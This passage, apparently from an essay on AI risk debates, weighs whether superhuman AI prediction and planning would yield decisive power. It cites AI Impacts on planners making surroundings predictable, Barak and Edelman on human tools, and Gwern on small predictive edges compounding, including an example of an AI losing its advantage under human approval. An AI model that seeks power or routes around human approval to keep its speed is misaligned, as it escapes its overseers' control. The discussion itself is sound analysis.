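However, a powerful planner might remove some of the unpredictability it faces. AI Impacts notes that planners tend to make their surroundings more predictable, and cites the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities are simpler than those that develop on their own.

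Barak and Edelman accept that AI will be very good at the testable parts, but expect people to have the same tools. That assumes people can use them without losing the speed that makes them powerful. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage when it had to work at human speed. A company whose human chief executive had to approve every decision might also lose much of its AI's advantage.

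The sides also differ on how much a small advantage in prediction matters. Gwern's argument that small advantages accumulate is strongest when there are many decisions. A trader who is right 51 per cent of the time on even bets of equal size has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets, ignoring fees. After ten bets the chance is 40 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for someone who guesses by tossing a coin. A slightly better forecaster could therefore win reliably in a business that depends on thousands of small decisions, but would have little advantage in a conflict that depends on a few large ones.
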